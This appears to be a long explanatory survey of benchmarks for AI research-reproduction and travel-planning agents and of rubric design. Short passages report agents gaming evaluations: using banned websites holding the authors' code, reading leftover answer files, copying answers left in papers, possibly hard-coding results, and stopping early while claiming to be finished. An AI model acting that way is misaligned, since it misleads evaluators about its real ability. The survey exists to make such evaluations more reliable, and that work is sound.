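PaperBench nevertheless has a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, that grades only the code. It keeps the 3,674 code leaves and drops the 4,076 execution leaves and 566 result leaves. Nobody has to run the experiments, so the agent doesn't need a GPU. Grading with an LLM judge costs about $10 per paper, down from about $66.

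For o1, scores on the code-only variant and the full benchmark had a correlation of 0.48 (r² = 0.23), so differences in the code-only score account for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score. Part of the rest may be noise, since scores on the same paper varied a lot between runs. But the variant can't distinguish code that works from code that only looks right, and the LLM judge agreed with people least often on code leaves.

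Other researchers use PaperBench Code-Dev because the full benchmark is expensive. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for example, reports results on a subset of Code-Dev, with agents limited to an hour. It therefore helps to check which version a PaperBench score comes from.

### Rerunning the work and banning the authors' code

When an agent finishes, PaperBench copies its repository to a fresh machine and runs reproduce.sh there. Only results from this run count, so an agent gets no credit for a results file it typed in by hand or an experiment that worked only because of something left over on its own machine. An attempt without a reproduce.sh fails every execution and result leaf.

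The team allowed up to 12 hours for the rerun, but the agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, so few of them can have repeated all of a paper's experiments.

Even with the rerun, a script could fake results by writing the paper's numbers into a new file each time it runs. The judge might miss this on result leaves, where it sees the script, its log and the files it produced, but not the rest of the source code. The fake would probably fail the code leaves, but Starace and colleagues say they cannot rule out loopholes in a rubric of this size.

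Agents may browse the web but may not use the authors' own code or anyone else's replication of the paper. The team listed banned websites for each paper. A simple program searched the agents' logs for those addresses, and a person reviewed each match. They found breaches in 10 of 646 runs: six by Gemini 2.0 Flash, three by DeepSeek-R1 and one by GPT-4o. The team gave all 10 a score of zero.

A text search finds only addresses that appear in a log. It would miss an agent that found a copy of the code on an unlisted site, or a model that had memorized the code during training. Memorization has probably become a bigger problem since 2025, because newer models are more likely to have trained on the papers' public repositories.

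### What the rubrics cost

At the limit of 15 minutes per leaf, a person would need at most about 104 hours to grade one attempt at an average paper, since 8,316 leaves across 20 papers is about 416 leaves per paper. Starace and colleagues found in early trials that experts took tens of hours. In a later cost comparison they assume 12 hours, which would be less than two minutes per leaf for an average rubric.

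These figures are compatible. Fifteen minutes was the limit for the slowest leaves, and many leaves are probably quick repetitions of the same check with different settings. Five very large rubrics also inflate the average. The median rubric has 192 leaves, which would take at most 48 hours.

Grading by hand is impractical for routine use. Even at 12 hours per attempt, grading three attempts by one model on each of the 20 papers would take 720 hours of expert time, so the team uses an LLM judge.

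Writing the rubrics was the slowest part of building PaperBench. Each rubric and its addendum took many tens of hours, and the team had trouble training other people to write them well. Models of the time, such as o1, were good at explaining papers but could not write a reliable rubric from start to finish.

A better grader would allow coarser rubrics. In one experiment, the team merged everything below the third level of a rubric tree and had the judge score each merged node from 0 to 1. On one submission, this cut the grading cost to a tenth and barely changed the total score, but the team also saw cases where merging worked badly.

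Another way to save labour is to have the agent reproduce a smaller part of each paper. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Replica, a set of tasks in which the agent has to recreate a single missing figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 310 tasks by removing results figures from 100 papers. Experts didn't have to spend weeks on each paper, but reproducing one figure may provide little evidence about the paper's other claims.

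### The human baseline and the scores of 2025

To learn what a good score would be, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. They collected three independent attempts to reproduce each of four papers, and assigned each participant to the papers that person felt most confident about. The participants worked part-time and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After a week, only the best of the three attempts at each paper continued.

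On the three papers where that attempt reached 48 hours of work, the humans averaged 41.4% and OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. o1 was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

The comparison favours the humans, because their figure is the best of three attempts while o1's is an average over repeated runs. Three papers are also too few to measure the gap precisely. But two working days would not have been enough for most of these papers, and even in 48 hours the humans earned less than half of the credit.

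In the main test on all 20 papers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%, o1 scored 13.2% and four other models scored 6.0% or less. Many agents stopped early, claiming they had finished or hit a problem they couldn't solve. The team then removed the option to stop and told the agents to work in small steps. This raised o1's score to 24.4% and lowered Claude's to 16.1%, so which of the two scored higher depended on the harness.

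All of these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a review from September 2026, found no later results for the comparison with humans. Current models would almost certainly score higher than o1 did, but estimating how much higher requires looking at newer benchmarks, which use different papers and rubrics.

### Supplying the code: CORE-Bench

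CORE-Bench avoids most rubric writing because the agent only has to rerun a paper's code and answer questions about the output. For one question, the agent must report which group in a heart study had the highest median on some measure. At the hardest level, the agent gets no installation instructions beyond the README file.

This simple grading supports a narrower claim. The questions cover only a few results from each paper, and the builders chose repositories that they had already managed to run and that took less than 45 minutes.

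The builders, who run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at Princeton, declared the benchmark solved in December 2025. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's own harness and 78% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The manual review then raised its score to 95%. The larger gain therefore came from changing the harness rather than from grading.

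The review found a subtle fault in the team's tolerances. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range predicted from those runs. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had no width, so an answer that differed only by rounding failed. Other tasks had questions with more than one reasonable interpretation.

The reported numbers are off by one. A score of 78% on 45 tasks means 35 passes. Eight more passes and one fewer task would give 43 out of 44, or 98%, but the team reports two remaining failures, or 42 out of 44, which matches the published 95%. The discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion, and it may have arisen because one of the eight answers had already counted as correct or because the deleted task had been a pass.

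A more serious problem is that the team first looked only for good answers that the program had rejected, which could only raise the score. The team later examined the passes as well, and *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 15 of the original tasks and shortcuts in 20. A typical shortcut was a file from an earlier run that contained the answer, so the agent could read it without running anything.

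The team corrected or removed these tasks and added ten new ones. On the resulting 39 tasks, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 89.7%. Its earlier 95% may therefore have included some undeserved passes, although the two sets of tasks are too different to be sure. The best agent scored 100%, and two agents also solved all 19 tasks in a new set drawn mostly from engineering and physics. Agents can now rerun research code reliably, at least when somebody has already shown that the code works.

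Agents score much lower when nobody has checked beforehand that a paper's results can be reproduced. RECLAIM (Salunkhe and colleagues) sets one target result for each of its 100 papers and groups the papers by what their authors released. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced the target for 41% of papers where code, data and trained models were all available. Where there was no code, it reproduced 12%, and the best agent, Muse Spark 1.2, reproduced 15%. These agents are weaker than the ones that solved CORE-Bench, so some of the difference between the two benchmarks is due to the models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's drop from 41% to 12% is better evidence of how much harder it is to write the code than to run it.

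The most common mistake in RECLAIM, made in 63 of 400 runs, was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Agents still gave up early, with failed attempts using an average of 29% of their allowed computing time.

### Reproduction in other sciences

*ReplicationBench* divides 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, most written by an author of the paper. For each task, the agent must report one or more numbers, and it gets credit only if all of them fall within the authors' tolerances. Unlike PaperBench, the benchmark has no rubric for the code. One of the easiest tasks is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions. One of the hardest is to write the core of a gravity simulation and measure its error. An agent that can do only the easy tasks still earns some credit, so the benchmark gives a form of partial credit without grading code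 or effort.

This takes much less work than a tree with hundreds of leaves, but a wrong number doesn't show where the work went wrong, so the team had to ask experts to read the agents' logs.

The published papers contain the answers, so the team removed them from the text that agents received. When it left them in, some agents scored 15 to 20 percentage points higher by copying. Models asked to guess the answers without running code got less than 9% right. The best model of 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 22% with code, so remembered answers could explain some of its score but not most of it.

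*ReplicatorBench* (2026) covers the social and behavioural sciences, where researchers often test a claim again on new data instead of repeating the original analysis. The agent has to find the new data itself. The benchmark has 39 claims to replicate and splits the work into three stages with 3,128 checkpoints, or about 80 per claim. *NatureBench* (2026) lists further benchmarks for materials science and particle physics.

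*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) is probably the broadest recent benchmark of this kind, with 93 tasks from fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics. The agent has to use the field's simulation software, and a simulation can run perfectly and give plausible numbers for the wrong physical system. This risk is less common in machine learning.

As in PaperBench, the graders rerun each submission on a clean machine and accept only newly generated evidence. The median task has 38 criteria. Building and validating a task took about ten hours of expert work, far less than a PaperBench rubric required, partly because each task covers one key experiment instead of a whole paper.

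### High scores without the central result

The invented rubric above gave 50% to an agent that never showed the new method to be better, and it would have given 80% to one that passed everything except that final comparison. Neither attempt shows whether the paper's claim holds.

This happened on a large scale in PaperBench. The table gives average scores by type of leaf, as percentages.

| Who made the attempt | Code | Execution | Results | Total |
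|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 21.0 |
| o1, without the option to stop early | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 | 41.4 |

In this setup, o1 earned 24.4% without matching any results. Even the human score came mostly from code. Judging from Claude's row, code leaves seem to carry a little under 60% of the total weight, so an agent could score more than half by writing excellent code and never running it. A PaperBench score of 40% therefore doesn't mean the agent reproduced 40% of the paper's findings.

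Agents have improved a great deal since then, but the gap remains. In *PRBench* (2026), which has 30 tasks from physics papers, the best agent scored 34% overall and no agent reproduced a single paper from start to finish. *PaperBenchX*, by Wu and colleagues, reports both an average score and the share of tasks on which an agent scored above 90%. GPT-6 Astra had the best average, at 59.1%, but scored above 90% on only 13 of the 93 tasks. Good intermediate work often did not lead to success. Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both building the model and running it, only 53 passed the 90% mark.

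The 90% threshold is useful but only partly answers the objection. If the central result carries less than 10% of the weight, an agent can miss it and still count as having reproduced the paper. A builder can avoid this by marking the leaves that state the central result and reporting separately how often agents pass all of them. RECLAIM goes further and counts a paper as reproduced only if the agent obtains the paper's one target result.

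Partial credit is still useful because it can show where agents get stuck, which a single pass rate would hide. In PaperBenchX, the breakdown by stage shows that agents are now fairly good at building and running simulations but much worse at producing evidence that supports the claim.

Partial credit also makes sense for capable agents, because sometimes the paper is wrong or its result depends on luck. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort that reproduced only 162 of 255 machine-learning papers without the authors' code. In RECLAIM itself, 76 runs followed the method faithfully but got results outside the tolerance. Nobody had reproduced those papers on the same computers, so the team could not tell whether the agent, random variation or the paper was at fault. Scoring such a run as zero would penalize an agent for honestly reporting what it found.

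A builder can reduce this uncertainty by having a person complete each task first. PaperBench has no such check, and Starace and colleagues don't expect even the original researchers' repositories to get full marks, because they are often incomplete or have bugs. For PaperBenchX, an expert wrote a working solution to every task and ran it on a clean machine before the task entered the benchmark. If an agent misses a result there, the cause is more likely to be the agent than the task.

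## Checking plans that must satisfy many constraints

The expert solutions in PaperBenchX show that each of its tasks has an answer. Showing this can take less work for a planning benchmark, because a program can check much of a plan without anyone carrying it out.

The program checks feasibility, or whether the traveller could follow the plan within the stated limits. The verdict doesn't depend on who is travelling. The program mostly compares facts to check, for example, that the museum visit ends early enough to catch the train and that the prices add up to no more than the budget.

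Quality is harder to check with code because it involves trade-offs. Suppose one hotel costs €60 more a night than another and saves forty minutes of travel a day. A program can calculate both figures, but it can't determine which hotel is better unless the traveller has said how much the time is worth to them, and people rarely include that in a request.

### How TravelPlanner works

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the benchmark that most later travel benchmarks extend or criticise. It uses a frozen database of nearly four million records, about 99% of them flights from March 2022. The attractions and driving distances are real, but the team assigned restaurants and rental rooms to cities at random and also randomised the cuisines and house rules. One sample plan therefore has a traveller in Charlotte, North Carolina, staying in a "Refurbished Room in Bushwick", a neighbourhood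 in Brooklyn. This is fair to the agents because they all search the same records, but knowing the real Charlotte doesn't help them much.

A program then built the requests from templates, choosing a departure city, a destination and dates at random for trips of three, five or seven days. Easy requests give a budget for one person. Medium requests are for groups and add one more requirement, and hard requests add several. GPT-4 turned each set of values into ordinary English. This produced 1,225 requests, of which 1,000 form the test set.

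The program checks 13 constraints. Five of them, which Xie and colleagues call hard constraints, come from the request: the budget, the type of room, house rules such as whether pets may stay, the cuisine and the means of transport. The other eight are "commonsense" rules that apply to every plan, although the request doesn't include them.

| Commonsense rule | What the program requires | Fact or convention? |
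|---|---|---|
| Within the database | Every flight, room, restaurant and attraction is in the records | Fact |
| Complete information | Nothing essential is missing, such as a room for the night | Fact |
| Current city | Each activity is in a city the traveller is in that day | Fact |
| Reasonable route | The changes of city make sense | Partly convention |
| Diverse restaurants | No restaurant appears twice | Convention |
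| Diverse attractions | No attraction appears twice | Convention |
| Consistent transport | The trip doesn't combine, for example, flying with driving oneself | Mostly convention |
| Minimum stay | The traveller stays as many nights as the room's owner requires | Fact |

To make sure every request had a solution, Xie and colleagues had 20 graduate students write a plan for each one. A plan counted only if it passed all the checks. Each plan took about 12 minutes and earned the student $0.80 on average.

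The team then reset each budget using the cost of the student's plan, because the original formula-based budgets might have been too generous. This makes the budget a real limit, but it also makes a task's difficulty depend on one student's choices. The students were paid $0.80 a plan and had little reason to look for the cheapest trip, so some of the budgets may still be easy to meet.

### Counting constraints or counting plans

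There are two ways to turn these checks into a score. Let n be the number of constraints that apply to a plan, and k the number it satisfies.

Micro pass rate = (sum of k over all plans) / (sum of n over all plans)

Macro pass rate = (number of plans where k = n) / (number of plans)

Suppose three plans must each satisfy ten constraints, and they satisfy 10, 9 and 9 of them. The micro pass rate is 28/30, or 93%. The macro pass rate is 1/3, or 33%, because only one plan satisfies all ten.

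Xie and colleagues calculate both rates separately for commonsense and hard constraints. Their main score, the final pass rate, is the share of requests for which the agent delivers a plan that satisfies every constraint of both kinds.

This score falls quickly as constraints accumulate. An agent that satisfies each of 13 independent constraints 95% of the time satisfies all 13 only about 51% of the time (0.95¹³). To satisfy all 13 in 95% of plans, it would need to satisfy each one 99.6% of the time. TravelPlanner is slightly easier because no request involves all 13 constraints. Easy requests involve nine, so an agent that satisfies each constraint 95% of the time would pass about 63% of them.

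Real constraints aren't independent, since a careless plan tends to break several at once. When the researchers gave GPT-4-Turbo all the information it needed, its final pass rate on the easy test requests was 8.0%, compared with the 4.9% predicted by multiplying its nine separate pass rates as if the constraints were independent.

A system can have a high micro rate without producing a usable plan. Xie and colleagues also tested a simple program that always chose the cheapest option and picked attractions at random. It passed 72% of the commonsense constraints in the test set, but none of its plans passed them all. The macro rate is closer to what a traveller cares about, but it depends on how many constraints the builder included, so macro rates from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

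Newer models still show a large gap between the two measures. In *PlanningBench* (2026), which covers a broader set of planning tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 92% of the checks on average but passed all of them on only 63% of tasks.

### Scores since 2024

When TravelPlanner came out, GPT-4-Turbo passed 6 of the 1,000 test requests (0.6%). It passed 4.4% when it didn't have to search for the information.

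Scores have since risen a great deal. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) reached 52.65% on the test set with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One agent divides the trip into days, and others plan the days in parallel. A shared ledger rejects any choice that would exceed the budget, repeat a venue or mix incompatible kinds of transport, so the system includes part of TravelPlanner's checker.

*LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026) raised the final pass rate of GPT-4o, an old model, to 45% by having a rule-based evaluator send weak plans back for revision. The paper gives the baseline's rate as 10%, 20% and 25% in different tables, so it is hard to say how much the evaluator added.

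The highest scores come from *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Its system plans transport, food, attractions and accommodation separately, then checks that the parts fit together. Wizwand's leaderboards list the system at 98.33% on *Planning on TravelPlanner Easy* and 93.33% on *Planning on TravelPlanner Medium*. These figures match 59 and 56 passes out of 60, so they probably come from the validation set, which has 60 requests at each level, rather than from the 1,000 test requests.

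The medium page also contains a mistake. It gives a micro rate of 89.17% and a macro rate of 93.33% for the hard constraints. Every medium request has two hard constraints, so a system that satisfies both in 93.33% of plans must satisfy at least 93.33% of the constraints.

TravelPlanner therefore seems close to solved on easy and medium requests, at least for systems designed around its rules. Xie and colleagues wanted the commonsense rules to test whether an agent makes sensible choices without instructions, and a system whose code enforces those rules can score well without demonstrating that ability. Building the rules in is still sensible engineering, since a travel company would also want software to check the budget.

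### Rules that reject good plans

Some of TravelPlanner's commonsense rules are doubtful. It fails a whole trip for repeating a restaurant, though a family may want breakfast at the same café every morning, and many people would happily go back to a favourite restaurant. It also treats flying and driving oneself as a conflict, so it would fail a plan to fly to Denver and then drive around Colorado.

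The sample plan in Xie and colleagues' instructions to agents breaks one of these rules by sending the traveller to the Olive Tree Cafe for breakfast on the second day and lunch on the third. The checker would fail the plan for repeating a restaurant, although that would be fine in a real itinerary. The instructions told some agents that meals should be varied, but told others only to follow common sense.

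The checker also misses real problems. Qu and colleagues compared the rules of several travel benchmarks and found that TravelPlanner doesn't check opening hours or whether activities are in chronological order, so a plan can pass even if it sends the traveller to a closed museum.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people define common sense differently and that their rules reflect their own consensus. The students' plans couldn't reveal where that consensus was wrong, because a student whose sensible plan failed had to change it. A benchmark builder would learn more by having people write plans before they see the rules. Someone could then review each failure and decide whether the plan or the rule was bad.

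The builder can also rescore the agents' plans with one rule removed, which takes little work. If many plans fail only because they break an unstated convention, the final pass rate largely measures whether agents follow that convention. The builder can then state the convention in the request, which makes it a real requirement, or move it to the quality score.

### Composing new conditions

TravelPlanner has a separately written check for each kind of requirement, so its requests can contain only five kinds beyond the basic details of the trip. *ChinaTravel* (Shao et al., 2026) instead uses a small formal language whose functions a builder can combine into new conditions. For example, a function for prices and one for distances could together express "dinner costs less than ¥200 and is within a kilometre of the hotel".

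An agent can use the same language to plan. A language model translates the request into formal conditions, and a search program looks for an itinerary that meets them. Shao and colleagues report that this approach satisfied the constraints in 37.0% of requests from people, about ten times the rate for language models alone. Yuan and colleagues' system has since reached 68.84%, according to Wizwand's *Travel planning on ChinaTravel (Human)*.

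The weak point of this approach is translating requests into formal conditions. If the model turns a vague wish into a strict condition, the search program may find no plan. Qu and colleagues adapted the ChinaTravel method to free-form requests from real users. With GPT-5.4 as the language model, fewer than 2% of the method's plans passed the format checks, compared with 89% when GPT-5.4 wrote the plans directly. They attribute this mainly to the method treating ambiguous wishes as hard constraints. A checker that relies on similar translation could make the same mistake and reject good plans, so a person should review the formal conditions before any agent starts.

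### Separating feasibility from other choices

In TravelPlanner, an agent can often choose a restaurant without affecting the rest of the trip. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldTravel*, wrote 150 tasks in five European cities where one choice limits the next. Museums have fixed entry times, visits have a minimum length, and each activity has to start late enough for the traveller to get there:

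start of next activity ≥ end of previous activity + travel time + arrival margin

If a museum visit ends at 12:30, the journey takes 25 minutes and the next museum requires visitors to arrive 15 minutes early, the next visit can't start before 13:10. Moving the first visit by half an hour may therefore make the whole afternoon's plan unworkable.

WorldTravel reports feasibility separately from what it calls optimality. The feasibility rate is the share of tasks where the plan satisfies every timing rule. The optimality score covers only the feasible plans, so a correct hotel booking can't make up for a missed train.

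When agents received the information as text, GPT-5.2 had the highest feasibility rate, 32.67%. Its rate fell to 19.33% when it received screenshots of web pages instead. Five people tested on a sample of 30 tasks reached 77.86%. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so current models may have closed much of this gap.

Wang and colleagues also gave models a structured list of all the timing information for 30 of the most tightly connected tasks. GPT-5.2 produced feasible plans for 36.67% of these tasks with or without the list, so it failed mainly because it had trouble fitting the activities together, not because it had trouble finding the opening hours.

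The average feasibility rate across models fell from 36.3% on tasks with six or seven hard constraints to 3.4% on tasks with ten or eleven. A model that satisfied each constraint about 86% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 36% of the smaller tasks and about a fifth of the larger ones. Having more constraints to satisfy therefore explains only part of the drop. The rest probably comes from constraints that interact, although the larger tasks may be harder in other ways too.

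"Optimality" here covers only whether the agent calculated the exact cost and chose the correct hotel, both of which have a single right answer. The team also blocked entry slots until many tasks had only one valid timetable. This makes grading reliable, but it removes most of the choice between good plans that makes travel planning open-ended.

The optimality scores are also hard to compare. GPT-5.2 scored 85.34% in the text setting, slightly above the human score of 84.76%, but its score covers only the third of tasks where it found a feasible plan, and those may be the easier ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score with screenshots is based on only two feasible plans. A fairer comparison would use only the tasks that both the model and the humans solved.

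### Checking facts against messy sources

In *VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), agents plan most of the trip by searching a frozen collection of 8,210 web documents and 4,146 images instead of tidy records. The collection deliberately includes outdated and false information. The grader uses a separate table of facts that the agents can't see. A language model extracted those facts from the documents, and people checked every entry.

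The program splits each plan into details, such as a flight's departure time or a hotel's name, and looks up each one in the hidden table. Numbers and times must match exactly, while names only have to be similar. This catches invented details that would look convincing to a reader. It doesn't check whether a detail suits the trip, so a poorly chosen hotel can pass if it exists in the table.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model on complex tasks, got 68.6% of the details right. The test included no models newer than 2025. GPT-4o's plans satisfied 84% of the coded constraints, but only about 5% of the plans satisfied all of them.

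VeriTrip's budget rule shows why reading a checker's code is useful. VeriTrip accepts plans that cost up to 1.5 times the user's budget, counting transport, hotels and tickets but not meals. A plan that costs $2,900 before food could therefore pass for someone with $2,000 to spend. A small tolerance makes sense when sources disagree about prices, but this one is far too large for a traveller with a fixed budget.

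VeriTrip also tests a skill besides planning, because the agent has to identify a destination from a cropped photo. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the place's name instead, the share of its plans that satisfied every constraint rose from 5.6% to 13.2%. The result without photos is the better measure of planning.

### Scoring quality after a feasibility check

A plan that satisfies every constraint isn't necessarily good. *TripTailor* (2025) compared model-written itineraries with real ones and found that fewer than 10% of the itineraries from the best models of the time matched human quality. For TripScore, Qu and colleagues asked travel experts which feasible plans they preferred and fitted a score to their choices.

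Few Trip.com users fill in a detailed constraint checklist, so TripScore has one set of minimal requests and one of free-form requests. The minimal requests are partly artificial, because the team kept each user's destination and length of stay but added preferences about budget, pace and physical effort from a fixed list. The free-form set keeps users' own words but leaves out requests of fewer than ten words and those that name attractions missing from the database.

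Grading starts with a feasibility gate. A plan that breaks the required format or invents details scores −3. One that passes those checks but breaks a commonsense rule, for example by visiting a museum when it is closed, scores 0. A feasible plan starts with 2 points and earns more for quality:

score = 2 + a × general quality + b × fit with preferences

Both quality terms run from 0 to 1. General quality is a weighted average of seven measures. Programs calculate five of them, including how full each day is and whether nearby sights are grouped together. A language model scores the other two, which cover famous landmarks and variety.

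The weights come from 1,468 pairs of plans, each judged by three experts. Qu and colleagues tried combinations of weights and kept the one whose rankings best matched the experts' majority choices.

The experts gave little weight to some of TravelPlanner's conventions. They gave the largest weights, 25% of general quality each, to the fullness of each day and the grouping of nearby sights, and 7% to never repeating an attraction. A repeated attraction would fail the entire plan in TravelPlanner, but here it lowers the score by at most 0.07 points.

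The weight on preferences, b, is 1.4 for free-form requests, so doing what the user asked matters more than all the general quality measures together. For minimal requests, b is only 0.1, possibly because the experts paid little attention to preferences that came from a list.

### What 60% agreement is good for

TripScore's finished score agreed with the experts' majority choice on 60.29% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The best LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro comparing the two plans directly, reached 60.09%. When TripScore and the judge used the same language model, TripScore's agreement was one to three percentage points higher for all four models tested. The 95% interval for TripScore's agreement runs from about 53% to 67%, so these differences are only weak evidence that TripScore is more accurate than an LLM judge.

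TripScore has a clearer advantage over judges that grade each plan separately. Those judges agreed with the experts on only 43% to 52% of pairs, partly because they often gave both plans the same mark, which counted as an error.

Agreement of 60% is too low for choosing between two feasible plans for a particular customer, though no formula could do very well at this, because the experts themselves often disagreed. The whole grader is more useful than the 60% figure suggests, because that figure leaves out the gate, which many plans fail. The gate alone can be used to distinguish Qwen3-8B, which passed the format checks on 27% of minimal requests, from GPT-5.4, which passed them on 82%.

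The score also works better for comparing systems over many requests than for comparing single plans. Qu and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with four versions of Qwen3-14B, one original and three with different training. On minimal requests, experts preferred GPT-5.4 in 70%, 55%, 50% and 48% of pairs. GPT-5.4 had the higher TripScore in 73%, 59%, 52% and 46%, which puts the four versions in the same order. These were the clearest cases, because the team kept only the pairs on which all three experts agreed.

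The team also trained the best of those four versions on the part of the score that programs calculate, then tested it with real users in Trip.com's planning service. Users accepted 16.1% of its itineraries, compared with 7.35% from the commercial model it replaced. Training on an imperfect score can apparently still improve a product, although the company was testing its own system and had an interest in a good result.

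On free-form requests, where people describe a trip in their own words, the coded rules can still reject a broken plan, but they give almost no help in ranking the systems that produce sound ones. On minimal requests, ranking the systems by the rules alone gave nearly the same order as the full score, with a rank correlation of 0.85. On free-form requests, that correlation was −0.07, while ranking by the language model's judgements alone gave a correlation of 0.88.

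## Writing and weighting a rubric

A person or a language model has to judge what coded rules can't, and a rubric lists what that grader should look for. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of rubrics with language models and lists four properties of a good one. The first two are that its criteria are written out and the relations between them are explicit. Most of the work goes into the other two, which are that a grader can judge each criterion separately and that different graders can check it and get the same result.

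### Writing a criterion

A good way to start is to ask the person who would receive the deliverable why they might send it back. Each reason can become a criterion if it meets four conditions:

- It states one thing. A grader can't mark "the venue is cheap and accessible" for a cheap venue with stairs at the entrance.
- The grader can settle it by looking at the deliverable, or at a source that the deliverable cites.
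- Any good solution can pass it, including one the rubric's author wouldn't have chosen.
- No other criterion already covers it.

Here are three weak criteria for the retreat near Lyon and for reproducing a paper, with better versions.

| Weak criterion | Problem | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is affordable and the venue is accessible | Two conditions, both vague | "The itemised costs add up to no more than €9,000" and, separately, "The venue states that wheelchair users can reach the bedrooms and the meeting room" |
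| The agent researched the travel times carefully | The grader sees the plan, not the research | Every train or coach in the plan appears in the operator's timetable for that date |
| The file train.py contains a class called NewMethod | Rejects correct code with other names | Code somewhere in the repository trains a model with the loss function given in the paper |

The last rewrite is harder to grade than the original, which a program can check by searching for the class name, because someone has to read the code to recognise a loss function. But the original measures very little, since an agent that never sees the rubric has no reason to choose that class name.

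A rubric writer can find double counting by imagining one mistake and counting how many criteria it would cause a response to fail. If a wrong hotel price fails the budget check, the accuracy check and the check on the director's note, the rubric penalizes one mistake three times. The writer may want a serious error to lose that many points, but it is better to do this openly through the weights.

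*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a criterion improves over two revisions. The benchmark has 101 requests for research reports, including one on whether social media has done society more good than harm. The first draft of one criterion for that request was "Did it talk about different stuff like politics?" The second required the report to identify a few key areas. The final version requires at least five domains of society and gives examples, such as mental health and the economy.

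Two graders can now count domains and get the same answer, but the number five may be arbitrary. The paper prints only part of the request, which mentions "key domains" without saying how many. Unless the rest gives a number, a thoughtful report on four domains would fail a requirement its author couldn't have known about.

Sharma and colleagues found that including the examples in brackets raised agreement between LLM judges and people by one to four points on a 100-point scale. They also tell the judge that the examples are not a complete list. Without that warning, a judge might reject a report for covering domains other than those listed.

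### Unstated requirements and faults

Sharma and colleagues distinguish explicit requirements, which are stated in the request, from implicit ones, which a well-informed person would expect anyway, such as a mention of side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment. Of the benchmark's 2,593 criteria, 39.4% are implicit and 27.7% are explicit. The rest cover matters such as combining sources, citations and clarity. In an average task, implicit criteria accounted for 45% to 49% of the failures of three research agents from 2025, so the agents did somewhat worse on these criteria than on the others.

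An "implicit requirement" may be only its author's taste. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), thirty people worked with an agent on abstracts for research papers or on charts, and a language model turned their corrections into criteria. About 70% of each person's criteria also appeared in most other people's rubrics for the same task. The rest were individual preferences. For example, one expert liked numbered points in an abstract and another avoided them.

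A builder can apply the same test by asking several people separately what they would expect from a good result. Anything most of them mention can go into the rubric as an implicit requirement. For the retreat, meatless meals would probably pass and a view of the river would not.

Some criteria describe faults, such as an invented price or an unsupported claim, and subtract credit when the fault is present. Sharma and colleagues give each criterion a weight from −5 to +5 and calculate:

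score = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights

The verdict is 1 if the deliverable satisfies the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a report satisfies a criterion worth 5, misses one worth 3 and partly commits a fault worth −4. It scores (5 + 0 − 2) / 8, or 37.5%.

They also calculate pass-or-fail scores by treating "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". This is stricter for ordinary criteria but more lenient for faults. The partly committed fault now loses no points, so the same report scores 5/8, or 62.5%. With pass-or-fail grading, the criterion should therefore specify how much of a fault is enough to lose the points, for example "at least one price appears on none of the cited pages".

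A criterion with a negative weight should describe the fault, not its absence. If a criterion with a weight of −4 reads "the plan does not invent prices", a grader may mark it as satisfied for a plan with no invented prices and subtract four points.

### How finely to split

Chen and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail in rubrics. The grader gives one overall verdict with a holistic rubric, scores several aspects on a scale with an analytic rubric, and answers yes-or-no questions with an atomic rubric. Most of the benchmarks described so far use atomic criteria where they can, but the number varies widely. ResearchRubrics has 20 to 43 per task, while PaperBench has more than 400 for an average paper.

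Splitting a criterion makes sense when an agent could get one half right without the other and a user would notice the difference. *PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 120 tasks in which agents edit PowerPoint presentations. One task was to remove the note "43 year horizon" from a chart. The first rubric had a single check for this, which reviewers split into one for the red text and one for the arrow beside it.

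For another task, replacing "Liability" with "Debt" throughout a presentation, they scored the proportion of instances that the agent had replaced. This gives partial credit without a separate criterion for every slide. But an agent that deleted every "Liability" would also get full marks on this check, so another criterion has to confirm that "Debt" has taken its place.

Splitting a criterion can also change the weights by accident. If a builder divides "the timetable is realistic" into five criteria and gives each the weight of the original, the timetable counts five times as much. PaperBench's tree prevents this because each branch keeps its share of the total. In a flat list, the builder can first set a weight for each topic and then divide it among the topic's criteria.

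Instead of splitting a criterion, a builder can allow partial marks, though the evidence on this is mixed. In ResearchRubrics, agreement between LLM judges and people (where 1 is perfect) was 0.72 to 0.76 with two possible verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Some of that drop is expected, because matching one of three verdicts is harder than matching one of two. The three agents ranked in the same order either way.

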